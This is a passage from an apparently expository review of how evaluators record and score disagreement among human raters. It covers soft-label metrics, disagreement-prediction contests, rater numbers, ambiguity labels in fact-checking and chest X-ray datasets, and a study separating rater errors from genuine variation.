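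*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) collected 50 judgements on each of about 500 such pairs from five existing datasets. Raters moved a slider to show how likely the statement was to be true. If people shared one opinion and applied it imprecisely, their answers should cluster around one point. For about a fifth of the pairs, two or more clusters fitted the answers better than one. The disagreement also persisted when raters saw more or less of the surrounding text.

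A year later, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) released ChaosNLI, which has 100 judgements per item. They chose roughly 3,000 of its items because the original five raters had split three to two. Many of these remained heavily contested with a hundred raters, which is enough to rule out chance as the main cause. Because Nie and colleagues selected these items for disagreement, ChaosNLI doesn't measure how common such items are. The best models of the time did little better than guessing on the most contested items, but those models are long out of date.

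Both studies are evidence that some disagreement among raters is not random error. They can't rule out a badly worded question as the cause, because a hundred raters who read the same vague instructions may disagree just as ten do.

### Scoring a system against a split vote

Evaluators use the splits by asking a system to predict the share of raters who will choose each answer, then comparing its prediction with the soft label. The soft label for the amateur reply is 0.6 toxic and 0.4 not toxic. Suppose system X predicts exactly that, while system Y predicts 0.99 and 0.01. Both give "toxic" the larger share, so both count as correct against the gold label.

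Cross-entropy, a common measure of how badly a prediction fits, separates them. It multiplies the human share for each answer by the logarithm of the predicted share, adds the results and reverses the sign:

X: −(0.6 × ln 0.60 + 0.4 × ln 0.40) ≈ 0.67

Y: −(0.6 × ln 0.99 + 0.4 × ln 0.01) ≈ 1.85

Lower scores are better. Nearly all of Y's penalty comes from giving a 1 per cent share to an answer that 40 per cent of the raters chose. A perfect prediction would score 0.67 on this item but zero on a unanimous one, so average cross-entropies are hard to compare between datasets with different amounts of disagreement.

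In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) propose soft accuracy, a score that is easier to read. They borrowed the idea from remote sensing, where one patch of ground may be partly forest and partly water. For each answer, they take the smaller of the human share and the predicted share, then add these up. For system Y that is 0.6 + 0.01 = 0.61, meaning Y predicted 61 per cent of the human judgements correctly. When raters are unanimous and the system is certain, soft accuracy equals ordinary accuracy.

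They compare it with existing measures, including one based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two sets of shares lie from their average. We can see how the measures differ by adding a system Z that favors the wrong side, but less confidently than Y favors the right one.

| System | Predicted toxic / not toxic | Matches majority? | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | Soft accuracy (higher is better) | Jensen-Shannon score (higher is better) |
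|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 / 0.40 | Yes | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Y | 0.99 / 0.01 | Yes | 1.85 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Z | 0.20 / 0.80 | No | 1.05 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

System X scores best on every soft measure. System Y is slightly ahead of Z on soft accuracy but clearly behind it on cross-entropy and the Jensen-Shannon score. Choosing a measure therefore means deciding how much to penalize a system that nearly ignores the minority.

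Soft accuracy can also mislead when one answer is rare. If raters call replies toxic only a tenth of the time, a system that always predicts "not toxic" with certainty has a soft accuracy of 0.90. Kurniawan and colleagues therefore also define a soft macro F1 score, which measures the overlap separately for each answer and gives the answers equal weight. The same system would have a soft macro F1 of about 0.47.

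### Checking the scores with lawyers

Kurniawan and colleagues asked whether people would consider predictions with better soft scores to be better. They used about 11,000 descriptions of legal problems from Justice Connect, an Australian organisation that provides free legal help. On average, 5.5 practising lawyers had labelled each description with one or more of 33 areas of law. Their agreement was modest, partly because they had different specialisms.

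Kurniawan and colleagues trained two language models, RoBERTa and LLaMA 3, to predict the lawyers' labels, using 13 training methods for each. In the test, 18 lawyers read a problem and chose the relevant areas themselves. They then saw the predictions of two methods and picked the more accurate one, though they could also choose both or neither. From about 1,200 comparisons, the researchers calculated how highly the lawyers rated each method and correlated those ratings with each measure's scores.

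Soft F1 matched the lawyers' preferences best for RoBERTa, and the Jensen-Shannon score matched them best for LLaMA. For LLaMA, ordinary F1 scores, which don't reflect the size of the split, were almost unrelated to the lawyers' preferences. These results support soft scoring, but the test had only about eight judgements for each pair of methods on each model. The lawyers had also just given their own answers, so some may have favoured the prediction closest to their own opinion over the one closest to the split across the profession.

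The same study tested whether systems can learn from disagreement among raters. Training on soft labels and training on every rater's answer as a separate example each beat training on majority votes in 68 of 78 combinations of dataset, model and measure. Many of the exceptions involved measures that count only matches with the majority. If the disagreement were pure noise, training on it should not have helped this much.

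### A contest in predicting disagreement

Learning with Disagreements, or LeWiDi, is a series of contests in which teams build systems to predict how raters will split. The third edition, in 2025, covered sarcasm, irony, natural language inference, and whether two questions mean the same thing. Fifteen teams submitted predictions. Systems predicted the soft label for each item in one task and each rater's answer in the other.

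The organisers, Leonardelli and colleagues, dropped cross-entropy because earlier work had found that it behaves counterintuitively. They scored irony and inference with the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. Sarcasm and question similarity had rating scales, so they used the Wasserstein distance, which penalises a system less for predicting a 4 than for predicting a 1 when the actual rating is 5.

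The table compares the best result on each dataset with a baseline that always gives the most frequent answer, or split of answers, in the training data. Lower numbers are better, but they are not comparable between rows.

| Dataset | Predicting the split: best | Baseline | Predicting each rater: best | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.746 | 1.170 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
| Irony | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.289 | 0.316 |
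| Question similarity | 0.983 | 3.231 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.233 | 0.595 | 0.124 | 0.345 |

A system called Opt-ICL won both tasks overall. Its makers trained a language model first on more than 40 other datasets in which raters often disagreed, then on the contest data. To predict a rater's answer, the model uses as many of that rater's earlier answers as fit in its prompt. The top three teams all predicted individual raters' answers first and derived the soft labels from those predictions.

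Irony remained difficult for the systems. The best one was wrong about an individual rater's answer 28.9 per cent of the time, compared with 31.6 per cent for always guessing the most common answer. No other team did significantly better than that guess. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect the task was difficult because it had so many raters, 506 across nine languages. The best systems did much better on question similarity and inference, where the same four people judged every item and explained their answers. The explanations helped, though an explanation can also reveal the answer it accompanies.

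The contest also produced evidence on what to record about raters. The Opt-ICL team found that a rater's earlier answers improved predictions greatly, while age, gender and other demographics made almost no difference. Another team, using a smaller model, found that nationality and ethnicity helped. If the first result holds more widely, a code that links each rater's answers may be more useful than a demographic profile. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the contest did not test how well the systems predict a new rater's answers.

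EXIST 2026's *Why EXIST?* describes a more recent contest, with the same approach, to detect sexism in memes and TikTok videos. Its 122 teams submitted 1,306 sets of predictions, 523 of them as soft labels. The organisers score definite answers against gold labels and predicted shares against soft labels. They exclude items on which no answer has enough votes from the gold-label scoring, so the most evenly split items count only in the soft-label scoring.

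### How many raters are enough

The soft label for the amateur reply looks more precise than it is. With ten raters, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on a share of 60 per cent is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10) ≈ 0.30

or 30 percentage points either way. The share of people who would call the reply toxic could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 90 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many raters, so 40 would bring it to about 15 points and 100 to about 10.

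A similar problem affects the contest results. The irony dataset has about five raters per item. If people in general split 60 to 40 on a reply, the split among five randomly chosen raters will be off by about 17 percentage points on average. The best system's predictions differed from the recorded splits by about 21 points, and some of that gap probably comes from the small number of raters rather than the system.

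A majority vote of ten raters is subject to the same chance variation, so this problem doesn't favour recording a single answer. If only 40 per cent of people would call the reply toxic, a panel of ten would produce six or more "yes" votes about one time in six. The gold label would then be "toxic" even though most people would disagree, and it wouldn't show that the vote had been close.

Recent estimates of how many raters are enough depend on what evaluators want to measure. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli trained models on subsets of the ChaosNLI judgements. The models needed about ten raters per item to learn the share of raters who chose each label, but 20 to 50 to learn which items cause disagreement. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that using more than 20 raters per item did little to improve estimates of how polarised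 raters are, and that some uncertainty remained however many raters there were.

Comparing two systems can require many raters per item. In simulations of numerical ratings, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that even with 1,000 items, at least 25 raters per item were needed to detect a difference between two systems' average errors. In the published version, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) concluded that even existing datasets with several answers per item have too few. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic about answers chosen from a fixed set of options. On every dataset they tested, a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

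These estimates treat each answer as independent, although one strict rater may judge hundreds of items strictly. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They simulated two systems by resampling real raters' answers, then changed 30 per cent of the second system's answers at random. On the smaller part of DICES, they needed 5,000 ratings to detect that the second system was worse when they compared majority labels, with 40 raters per conversation. When they compared the shares directly, they needed 1,000 ratings, but with 100 raters on each of ten conversations. With 20 per cent of the answers changed, they needed 2,500 ratings when comparing shares, and could not detect the difference by comparing majority labels even with 50,000.

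Keeping every rater's answer can make an evaluation cheaper, provided that many people rate each item. The usual three to five raters per item would often be too few, but the right number varies a lot. On a dataset of toxic comments, Pandita and Welty's team found that one rater per comment was the most efficient choice for comparing majority labels. That dataset has few raters per comment to resample from, which may have influenced the result.

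Evaluators with a fixed budget must choose between rating more items and collecting more ratings for each one. Having ten raters judge each of the 200 chatbot replies takes 2,000 ratings. For the same money, 40 raters could judge each of 50 replies. Evaluators would then know much more about how people see each reply, but the margin of error on the 15 per cent toxicity rate would double from about 5 points to about 10, counting only the error from the choice of replies.

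### The reasons behind six to four

Adding raters makes the 0.6 more precise but doesn't explain why the raters disagree. Most of the causes that could split ten raters could also split a thousand, and some of them lie in the instructions or the raters rather than in the item. This weakens the claim that disagreement carries information about the item. Basile and colleagues accept that disagreement can come from the rater, the item or the context, and want datasets to record which. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that telling mistakes from real variation remains a practical problem.

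Rater codes can help narrow down why raters disagreed. If the four dissenters also answer "no" to most other condescending replies but "yes" to insults, they probably have a narrower standard of toxicity. If each of them agrees with the majority on similar replies, carelessness or something peculiar to this reply is a more likely explanation. Their answers can't show, though, whether a narrower standard comes from their values or from how they read the instructions.

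Each row also contains only the answer that the rater chose. A hundred more forced choices would show more precisely which answer raters prefer, but not how many found both answers reasonable.

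## The case for labels that mark ambiguity and contradiction

Votes show that raters disagree, but only the individual rater knows whether the other answer also seemed reasonable, whether the evidence pointed both ways, or whether information was missing. Some researchers therefore want annotation schemes to have raters record this.

Evaluators can let raters mark ambiguity and contradiction with a single extra option or a form with half a dozen fields. Longer forms record more, but they take more time and give raters more chances to make mistakes.

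### A "maybe" with a definition

The simplest change is to add one option, such as "maybe", "can't tell" or, when raters compare two replies, "tie". Without a definition, raters will use it to mean different things. One may mean that the amateur reply is mildly toxic, another that nobody could answer without seeing the user's message, and a third that she hasn't made up her mind. The instructions could tell raters to choose "maybe" if a careful reader could defend either answer. They could also reserve "tie" for two replies that are equally good and add a separate option for raters who can't tell which is better.

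Klugmann and Kondermann (2025), in *Quantifying Ambiguity in Categorical Annotations*, propose a measure for schemes with a "can't solve" option. They define an item's ambiguity as the probability that one rater finds the task unsolvable or, failing that, gives a different answer from a second rater who also found it solvable:

ambiguity = c + (1 − c) × (1 − the sum of the squared shares)

Here c is the share of raters who chose "can't solve", and the squared terms are each answer's share of the remaining votes. With six "yes" votes and four "no" votes, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. If all ten raters chose "can't solve", the ambiguity would be 1, the maximum.

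A single ambiguity score can still lose what the extra option recorded. Five "yes" and five "no" responses give an ambiguity of 0.5. So do five "yes" and five "can't solve" responses, even though everyone who gave an answer agrees. Evaluators who use the measure should publish c alongside it.

Raters who can mark a text as unclear don't necessarily overuse the option. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a dataset whose raters could mark a text as very unclear instead of naming its emotions. They did so in 3,411 of 211,225 rows, or 1.6 per cent. We can't tell from that figure alone whether the other texts were clear or whether raters preferred to guess.

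### Sets of answers and probabilities

When there are several options, a response set preserves more information than a "maybe". Suppose a rater can label the amateur reply "insult", "threat", "condescension" or "harmless". If the rater hesitates between "condescension" and "harmless", a response set records both labels and so shows that the rater has ruled out a threat. It doesn't record which label the rater prefers or how strongly.

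Evaluators can get that information by asking each rater for probabilities. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, tried this with 248 people and 1,000 small, blurry pictures of things like frogs, trucks and aeroplanes. They chose mostly pictures on which earlier raters had disagreed. For each picture, people gave the most likely of ten categories and its probability. They could also give a second category with its probability, and list any categories they could rule out.

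The earlier labels came from about 51 raters per picture, who each picked a single category, while Collins and colleagues used about six raters per picture. They trained image classifiers on each set of labels and measured how well the classifiers predicted the split of the earlier raters' votes on other pictures. They also simulated a response set without probabilities by keeping only each person's top two categories.

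| What each rater gave | Raters per picture | Seconds per rater | Total seconds per picture | Classifier's cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One category | 51 | 1.8 | 92 | 1.29 |
| Top two categories, no probabilities | 6 | 12.8 (estimated) | 77 | 1.30 |
| Probabilities and ruled-out categories | 6 | 32 | 192 | 1.28 |

The three classifiers did about equally well, given margins of error of 0.06 or more. Asking for probabilities required far fewer raters but took twice as much rater time in total. Collins and colleagues accept that the benefit is unclear once time is counted. Asking for probabilities looks better when raters are scarce, as medical specialists are. With only one or two raters per picture, the classifiers trained on probabilities did better on nearly every measure.

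Collins and colleagues also conclude that probabilities are more useful than a plain choice of two categories. Their evidence is thin, because most of the differences are within the margins of error. The simulated response set would have taken less than half the time if each of the five things they asked for took equally long. The experiment tested labels for training a classifier, so a scheme for scoring chatbots might give different results.

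What the probabilities mean is also somewhat unclear. Collins and colleagues asked people to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so an answer of 60 per cent could express a person's own doubt or a prediction that others would disagree. Asking the rater was supposed to keep these two apart. Collins and colleagues also warn that two people may mean different things by "50%".

### Belnap's four values

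None of these formats shows whether a rater hesitated because there was too little evidence or because it conflicted. In 1977 the logician Nuel Belnap published a logic that keeps the two apart, building on work by J. Michael Dunn. Bílková, Frittella and colleagues (2023), in *Describing and Quantifying Contradiction between Pieces of Evidence*, explain that its values describe the information available about a statement, which may be wrong, and not whether the statement is actually true. To find the value, one asks two separate questions:

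| Does the information support the claim? | Does the information count against it? | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | Yes | False |
| Yes | Yes | Both |
| No | No | Neither |

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so one contradictory entry would make a whole database useless for reasoning. Belnap's logic avoids this because a contradiction about one statement doesn't imply unrelated statements.

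The four values can be placed on two scales. One runs from false to true, with "both" and "neither" halfway along it. The other runs from no information to contradictory information, with "neither" at the first end and "both" at the second. A single "unsure" option captures only the first scale, so it merges "both" and "neither".

Two raters could be unsure about the amateur reply for different reasons. One thinks that nobody can judge it without the user's message, so she answers "no" to both questions. The other answers "yes" to both, because the reply belittles the user but also warns him against a dangerous shortcut. If they had only an "unsure" box, both would tick it, and the evaluators would not know whether to show raters the missing message or to write a rule about how to weigh tone against safety.

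Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, makes the same distinction for fact-checking. More evidence can in principle fix a lack of evidence, but it can't fix a conflict in which nothing was missing. That claim is a little too strict, since a better source can sometimes settle a conflict. Still, searching for missing evidence and deciding how to weigh existing evidence are different tasks.

A response set containing both "yes" and "no" has the same weakness as the "unsure" box. A rater may accept both answers because they lack the message and either answer could turn out to be right, or because they see reasons on both sides and each answer is defensible.

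Almost any claim has something to be said against it, so a rater with a firm verdict could honestly answer "yes" to both of Belnap's questions. The instructions must therefore state how much support a "yes" requires.

### "Conflicting evidence" in fact-checking

*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a fact-checking dataset with a label for conflicting evidence. The dataset contains 4,568 claims that journalists at 50 organisations had checked. Raters broke each claim into questions, answered them with evidence from the web, chose one of four verdicts (supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking), and explained the verdict in writing.

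Xu gives the example of a claim in the dataset that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about people with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. Labeling the claim "supported" or "refuted" would lose the qualification, and "not enough evidence" would be wrong because there is plenty of evidence.

The fourth verdict, however, covers two different problems. Schlichtkrull and colleagues use it when sources disagree and also when a claim is cherry-picked, meaning that it is technically true but misleads by leaving out context. The sources on a cherry-picked claim may agree completely. An outsider can't tell from the label alone which problem a claim has, but can look for it in the written explanation. *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024) records a narrower definition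 for human evaluators in a later competition on the dataset, who were to choose the fourth verdict if a claim had both supporting and refuting evidence.

It is also unclear how reliably people apply the category. A second group of raters relabelled 100 claims, and overall agreement was 0.619 on a version of kappa suited to uneven categories. Xu points out that Schlichtkrull and colleagues do not report agreement for each verdict. Since only 6 to 8 per cent of the claims have the fourth verdict, a sample of 100 would contain about seven, which is too few to measure agreement on that verdict.

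AI systems do badly on this category. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares ten methods, whose F1 scores on it ranged from 0 to 0.22. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.14. The paper attributes the low scores to instructions that mix two decisions. A competing team, in *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024), attributed poor performance to the shortage of training examples. Both explanations are plausible, but the category's double definition is probably not the main problem, because the best method reached only 0.26 on "Not enough evidence", which is about as rare and has a single definition.

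Schlichtkrull and colleagues also tested something close to Belnap's scheme. Their baseline system labelled each piece of evidence as supporting the claim, refuting it or being irrelevant to it. The system classified a claim as conflicting if there was evidence on both sides, and as "not enough evidence" if there was none on either side. Even when the system received the raters' evidence, only 10 per cent of the claims it classified as conflicting had that verdict in the dataset. It often misclassified background information about a true claim as evidence against it. One such mistake was enough to change the verdict, so a scheme that records support on each side needs to exclude trivial objections.

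The dataset preserves conflict between sources but not between raters. Two raters gave a verdict on each claim, and if they differed, new raters repeated the work. If the new verdicts differed too, Schlichtkrull and colleagues discarded the claim. An auditor therefore cannot find the claims that most divided careful raters.

### A full record for the amateur reply

A reason code is a short explanation that the rater picks from a fixed list. It can distinguish cases that "unsure", a response set and AVeriTeC's fourth verdict group together. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) cites a list of nine types of uncertainty in medical reports that common labelling software can't tell apart. Three codes might be enough for the amateur reply: "message missing", "guidelines unclear" and "reasons on both sides". But raters can't record a reason that isn't on the list, and a hurried rater may pick the first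 code that seems to fit.

Suppose the evaluators ask for a response set, a reason code from anyone who accepts both answers, the criterion the rater applied, and the answer the rater would give if forced, with a confidence. They also store the version of the guidelines. Version 1 contains only Goyal and colleagues' definition of toxicity, with its test of whether the language would drive someone away, and version 2 adds the rule that condescension counts. The ten raters might then produce this record:

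| Rater | If forced | Confidence | Options accepted | Reason code | Criterion applied | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 90% | Yes | – | Condescension counts | 2 |
| 2 | Yes | 85% | Yes | – | Condescension counts | 2 |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | Yes | – | Condescension counts | 2 |
| 4 | Yes | 55% | Yes, no | Message missing | Condescension counts | 2 |
| 5 | Yes | 60% | Yes, no | Message missing | Condescension counts | 2 |
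| 6 | Yes | 55% | Yes, no | Reasons on both sides | Would drive the user away | 1 |
| 7 | No | 90% | No | – | Open insults only | 1 |
| 8 | No | 85% | No | – | Open insults only | 1 |
| 9 | No | 55% | Yes, no | Message missing | Condescension counts | 2 |
| 10 | No | 80% | No | – | Blunt warnings are fine | 2 |

The forced answers still split six to four for "toxic". But the six raters who accept only one answer split three to three, and the other four accept both, so seven raters accept each answer. The majority for "toxic" comes entirely from the four who accept both, most of whom chose "toxic" when they had to pick one.

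The evaluators can also see that they should show the user's message to raters 4, 5 and 9. Raters 7 and 8 should rate the reply again, because they followed the old guidelines, which didn't mention condescension. If both changed their answers, the vote would be eight to two.

Rater 10 used the new guidelines but applied a criterion they rule out. That is a mistake if the evaluators are enforcing a policy, but an opinion worth keeping if they are surveying what people think of the reply.

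Evaluators can use some fields to check others. If rater 10 had answered "no" but given "condescension counts" as the criterion, the mismatch might indicate a misclick. But the evaluators still depend on the raters' own explanations. A rater who skimmed the reply could blame the missing message, and a rater who disliked it on instinct could choose a reasonable-sounding criterion afterwards.

### What happened to "uncertain" chest X-rays

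Medical imaging has a long record of how people use an "uncertain" label. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) released 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, with labels from software the team wrote to read the radiologists' reports. The software labelled each of 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain, and left a finding blank if the report didn't mention it. Nobody asked the radiologists to mark their uncertainty, so the software had to infer it from phrases like "may represent".

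The label was too common to disregard. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, 12.8 per cent of the training examples were uncertain and only 6.8 per cent were positive. But most models needed a yes or no, so Irvin and colleagues tried five rules:

- ignore the uncertain labels
- count them all as negative
- count them all as positive
- train a model on the definite labels and let it estimate a probability for the others
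- train the model to treat "uncertain" as a third category.

They tested the resulting models on 200 cases that three radiologists had labelled. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Finding | Ignore | Negative | Positive | Model's estimate | Third category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) | 0.818 | 0.811 | 0.858 | 0.833 | 0.821 |
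| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.832 | 0.831 | 0.854 |
| Consolidation | 0.938 | 0.932 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.941 | 0.935 | 0.928 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.934 | 0.932 | 0.936 |

No rule was best for every finding, and the gap between the best and worst rules was statistically significant only for atelectasis and cardiomegaly. Irvin and colleagues suggest that the best rule varied because "uncertain" meant different things. Radiologists who wrote "possible atelectasis" usually thought it likely, so counting those cases as positive worked well. They also often wrote "atelectasis versus consolidation", and the software marked both as uncertain. When experts reviewed such cases, they often found atelectasis and no consolidation. Many uncertain cases of cardiomegaly were borderline enlargements,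 while others came from phrases like "stable cardiac contours", which fit a normal or an enlarged heart.

A reason code or a probability might have separated these meanings. Irvin and colleagues recorded something similar for the 200 test cases, letting radiologists choose "uncertain likely" or "uncertain unlikely" as well as "present" or "absent". The researchers then merged the four answers into yes and no and took a majority vote, so they scored the models against definite labels.

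Later researchers did not settle on one rule for uncertain findings. *A generalized deep learning model for multi-disease Chest X-Ray diagnostics* (2020) counted them as positive because that was closest to the labelling in its other datasets. *More Than Positive and Negative* (2024) still called the treatment of these labels an open problem.

The rule for counting uncertain findings can change what a test measures. Shahid and Iqbal (2026), in *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design*, scored their models twice on 1,349 examinations. Counting uncertain findings as positive gave 45 cases of edema, and counting them as negative gave 20. The models ranked in broadly the same order both times. Shahid and Iqbal conclude that the two rules define different things to predict, rather than giving two estimates of one truth.

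Scoring AI models only on findings with a definite label can make a test much smaller. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*. In a dataset labelled with CheXpert's software, it reduced one model's scorable answers from 18,547 to 3,912, because most findings were uncertain or unmentioned. Yu and colleagues state that their results apply only to the labelled subset. Those cases are probably easier, since the radiologists were willing to commit to an answer.

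Others have tried to replace the label with a measure of certainty. Rabaey, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports*, gave each of 2,066 hedged findings a probability. Language models compared pairs of sentences to decide which expressed more certainty, and the researchers turned the resulting ranking into probabilities. On average, six doctors agreed with the ranking on 78 per cent of 50 test pairs. That supports the order of the phrases but not the exact probabilities. *CLEAR* (2025) describes asking radiologists to choose among five levels, from "confidently present" to "confidently absent". The researchers then merged these into positive, negative and unclear, counting "likely present" as positive.

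CheXpert's label left a difficult decision to its users, who made it inconsistently, as defenders of a single answer would expect. But Shahid and Iqbal could test both rules only because the uncertain cases had their own label. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that ChestX-ray14, another large dataset, often turns uncertain findings into yes or no. Users of that dataset can't recover which of those findings were uncertain.

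### The cost of asking more

If the extra fields added 30 seconds to each rating, having ten raters judge all 200 chatbot replies would take about 17 more hours. If those 30 seconds doubled the time per rating, a fixed budget would pay for five raters per reply instead of ten. Evaluators would know more about each rater's reasons, but their estimates of how common each view is would be less precise. The margin of error on a 60 per cent share would rise from about 30 percentage points to about 43.

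They could save time by requesting a reason code only from raters who accept both answers, as in the record above. But hurried raters would soon learn that they can skip a question by choosing a single answer, and some would hide their doubts. Requesting a reason from everyone removes that incentive but takes more time. They could also collect full records only for a random sample of replies and for replies with close votes.

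Raters also need more training to learn what separates "message missing" from "guidelines unclear", and what 60 per cent confidence means. AVeriTeC's fourth verdict suggests that raters need more than a plausible name for a category. Even experts may use the same scale differently. *CLEAR* warns that cautious radiologists may choose "uncertain" when the evidence suggests a finding is likely.

More fields also give raters more ways to disagree. The ten raters in the record above form 45 pairs, of which 21 gave the same forced answer, but only seven pairs matched on the options accepted, the reason code and the criterion. Raw agreement would fall from 47 to 16 per cent, although the raters and their opinions are the same. Evaluators should therefore measure agreement separately for each field, and should not compare agreement on a detailed form with agreement on a yes-or-no question.

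Optional fields make agreement even harder to interpret. In one dataset analysed in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, a rater gave a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 texts and almost never filled in the optional second and third labels. Restricting the comparison to those 184 texts raised this rater's agreement with one colleague about fivefold. Part of the rise may have come from the choice of texts, since the other two raters also agreed more on them. A blank second label could mean that the rater saw no second emotion or that they just moved on. An explicit "no other answer is reasonable" option would distinguish these cases but would add one click per item.

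## Whether recorded disagreement reflects mistakes, unclear instructions or real differences

The three positions lead to different advice partly because they rest on different assumptions about why raters disagree. If most dissenting answers are mistakes, keeping every answer mainly preserves noise, and evaluators would do better to correct the mistakes and publish one label. If raters disagree because nobody defined "toxic" properly, the six-to-four vote on the amateur reply is evidence of a bad question, and more raters or longer forms would add expense without fixing it. Keeping the dissent is most worthwhile if careful raters who understood the question still answer it differently.

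### Labelling as measurement

Harvey and colleagues treat labelling as a form of measurement. They drew on 132 publications from 1972 to 2026 and on hour-long interviews with ten researchers in North America who had all labelled data themselves. Borrowing from the social sciences, they describe measurement in four stages. Evaluators define the concept, turn the definition into an instrument, apply it to the items and check the results. For the chatbot, evaluators would decide what toxicity is, write the question and instructions, collect the ratings, and then check whether the ratings are reliable and valid. Ratings are reliable if repeating the measurement gives the same result, and valid if they capture the concept the evaluators had in mind.

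Agreement between raters is evidence only of reliability, and a team can raise it while measuring the concept less well. One interviewee's team labelled trial transcripts for sexist stereotypes, such as references to a woman wanting sex. Frequent interruptions made it hard to decide whether a broken-up exchange contained one reference or three. To improve agreement, the team labelled longer stretches of text and counted the exchange once. The interviewee pointed out that a claim listeners hear five times is likely to affect them more than one they hear once, but the labels no longer record the repetition.

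A single published gold label doesn't prove that its makers saw only one reasonable answer. Three of the ten interviewees thought that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they needed a single gold label for the next step of their projects. Interviewees also pursued high agreement because outsiders expect it, even when they doubted that it was the best sign of quality. Ten interviews are too few to show how common this is.

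Misjudging why raters disagree can also hurt them. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who often treated all low-agreement answers as errors, and who rejected the work of large numbers of raters without paying them.

### Asking raters to check their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from real variation by having raters reconsider their answers. Four people with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI, the natural language inference dataset with a hundred judgements per item. They could give an item more than one label, and they wrote a sentence explaining each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being shown who wrote it.

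Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation. In one item, the context says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. The four raters gave three different labels:

- Two raters answered "neither", because the context gives no maximum price. Everyone accepted their explanations.
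- One rater answered that the statement follows from the context. All four later rejected the explanation, including its author.
- One rater answered that the context contradicts the statement, because it says cents and not dollars. The author later rejected this explanation, but two of the other three accepted it.

By the definition, "contradicts" is an error here, although half of the raters still found it reasonable.

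The raters gave 878 labels across the 500 items, counting each label once per item however many people chose it. Of these, 129 (14.7 per cent) were errors. Errors made up a quarter of the "contradicts" labels and a fifth of the "follows" labels, but only 6 per cent of the "neither" labels. Removing the errors reduced the average from 1.76 labels per item to 1.50, so about two-thirds of the labels beyond one per item remained.

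These items had all divided earlier raters, so the error rate in an ordinary dataset may be quite different.

The error rate also depends on whose approval counts. If a label needed the approval of at least two of the other three raters, 27 per cent of the labels would fail instead of 14.7 per cent. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only labels that the raters who gave them still accepted, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only labels that other raters accepted. But requiring other people's approval brings back a kind of majority vote, so a reading that only one person finds sensible would count as a mistake. Relying on the rater's own approval can let mistakes through, because someone who misunderstood the instructions in the first round may misunderstand them again in the second.

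The first round took each rater 26 hours, and the second added about 15. In total, the four raters spent roughly 20 minutes on each item, which few evaluators could do for a large test set.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues therefore tested whether cheaper methods could find the 129 errors. Each method ranked all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The table shows how many of each method's top 100 labels were errors.

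| How the method ranked the labels | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|
| At random | 15 |
| By how hard a small language model found each label to learn | 24 |
| By the votes of ChaosNLI's 100 crowd workers, fewest first | 35 |
| By the votes of the four raters, fewest first | 42 |
| By GPT-4's opinion of the explanations | 46 |
| By the other raters' approvals, fewest first | 47 |

GPT-4 nearly matched the other raters on the top 100 but did clearly worse over the whole ranking. It is also an old model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do. The definition of an error favours the methods that count votes, because a label counts as an error only if everyone who gave it later rejects it. That takes one rejection for a label that one person gave, but four for a label that four people gave.

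Low vote counts were a poor guide to which labels were wrong. Of the 100 labels with the fewest crowd votes, 35 were errors, but at least 54 were valid labels on items that had more than one valid answer. An evaluator who cleaned the data by deleting these labels would have removed more valid answers than mistakes.

### Separating the item, the rater and the occasion

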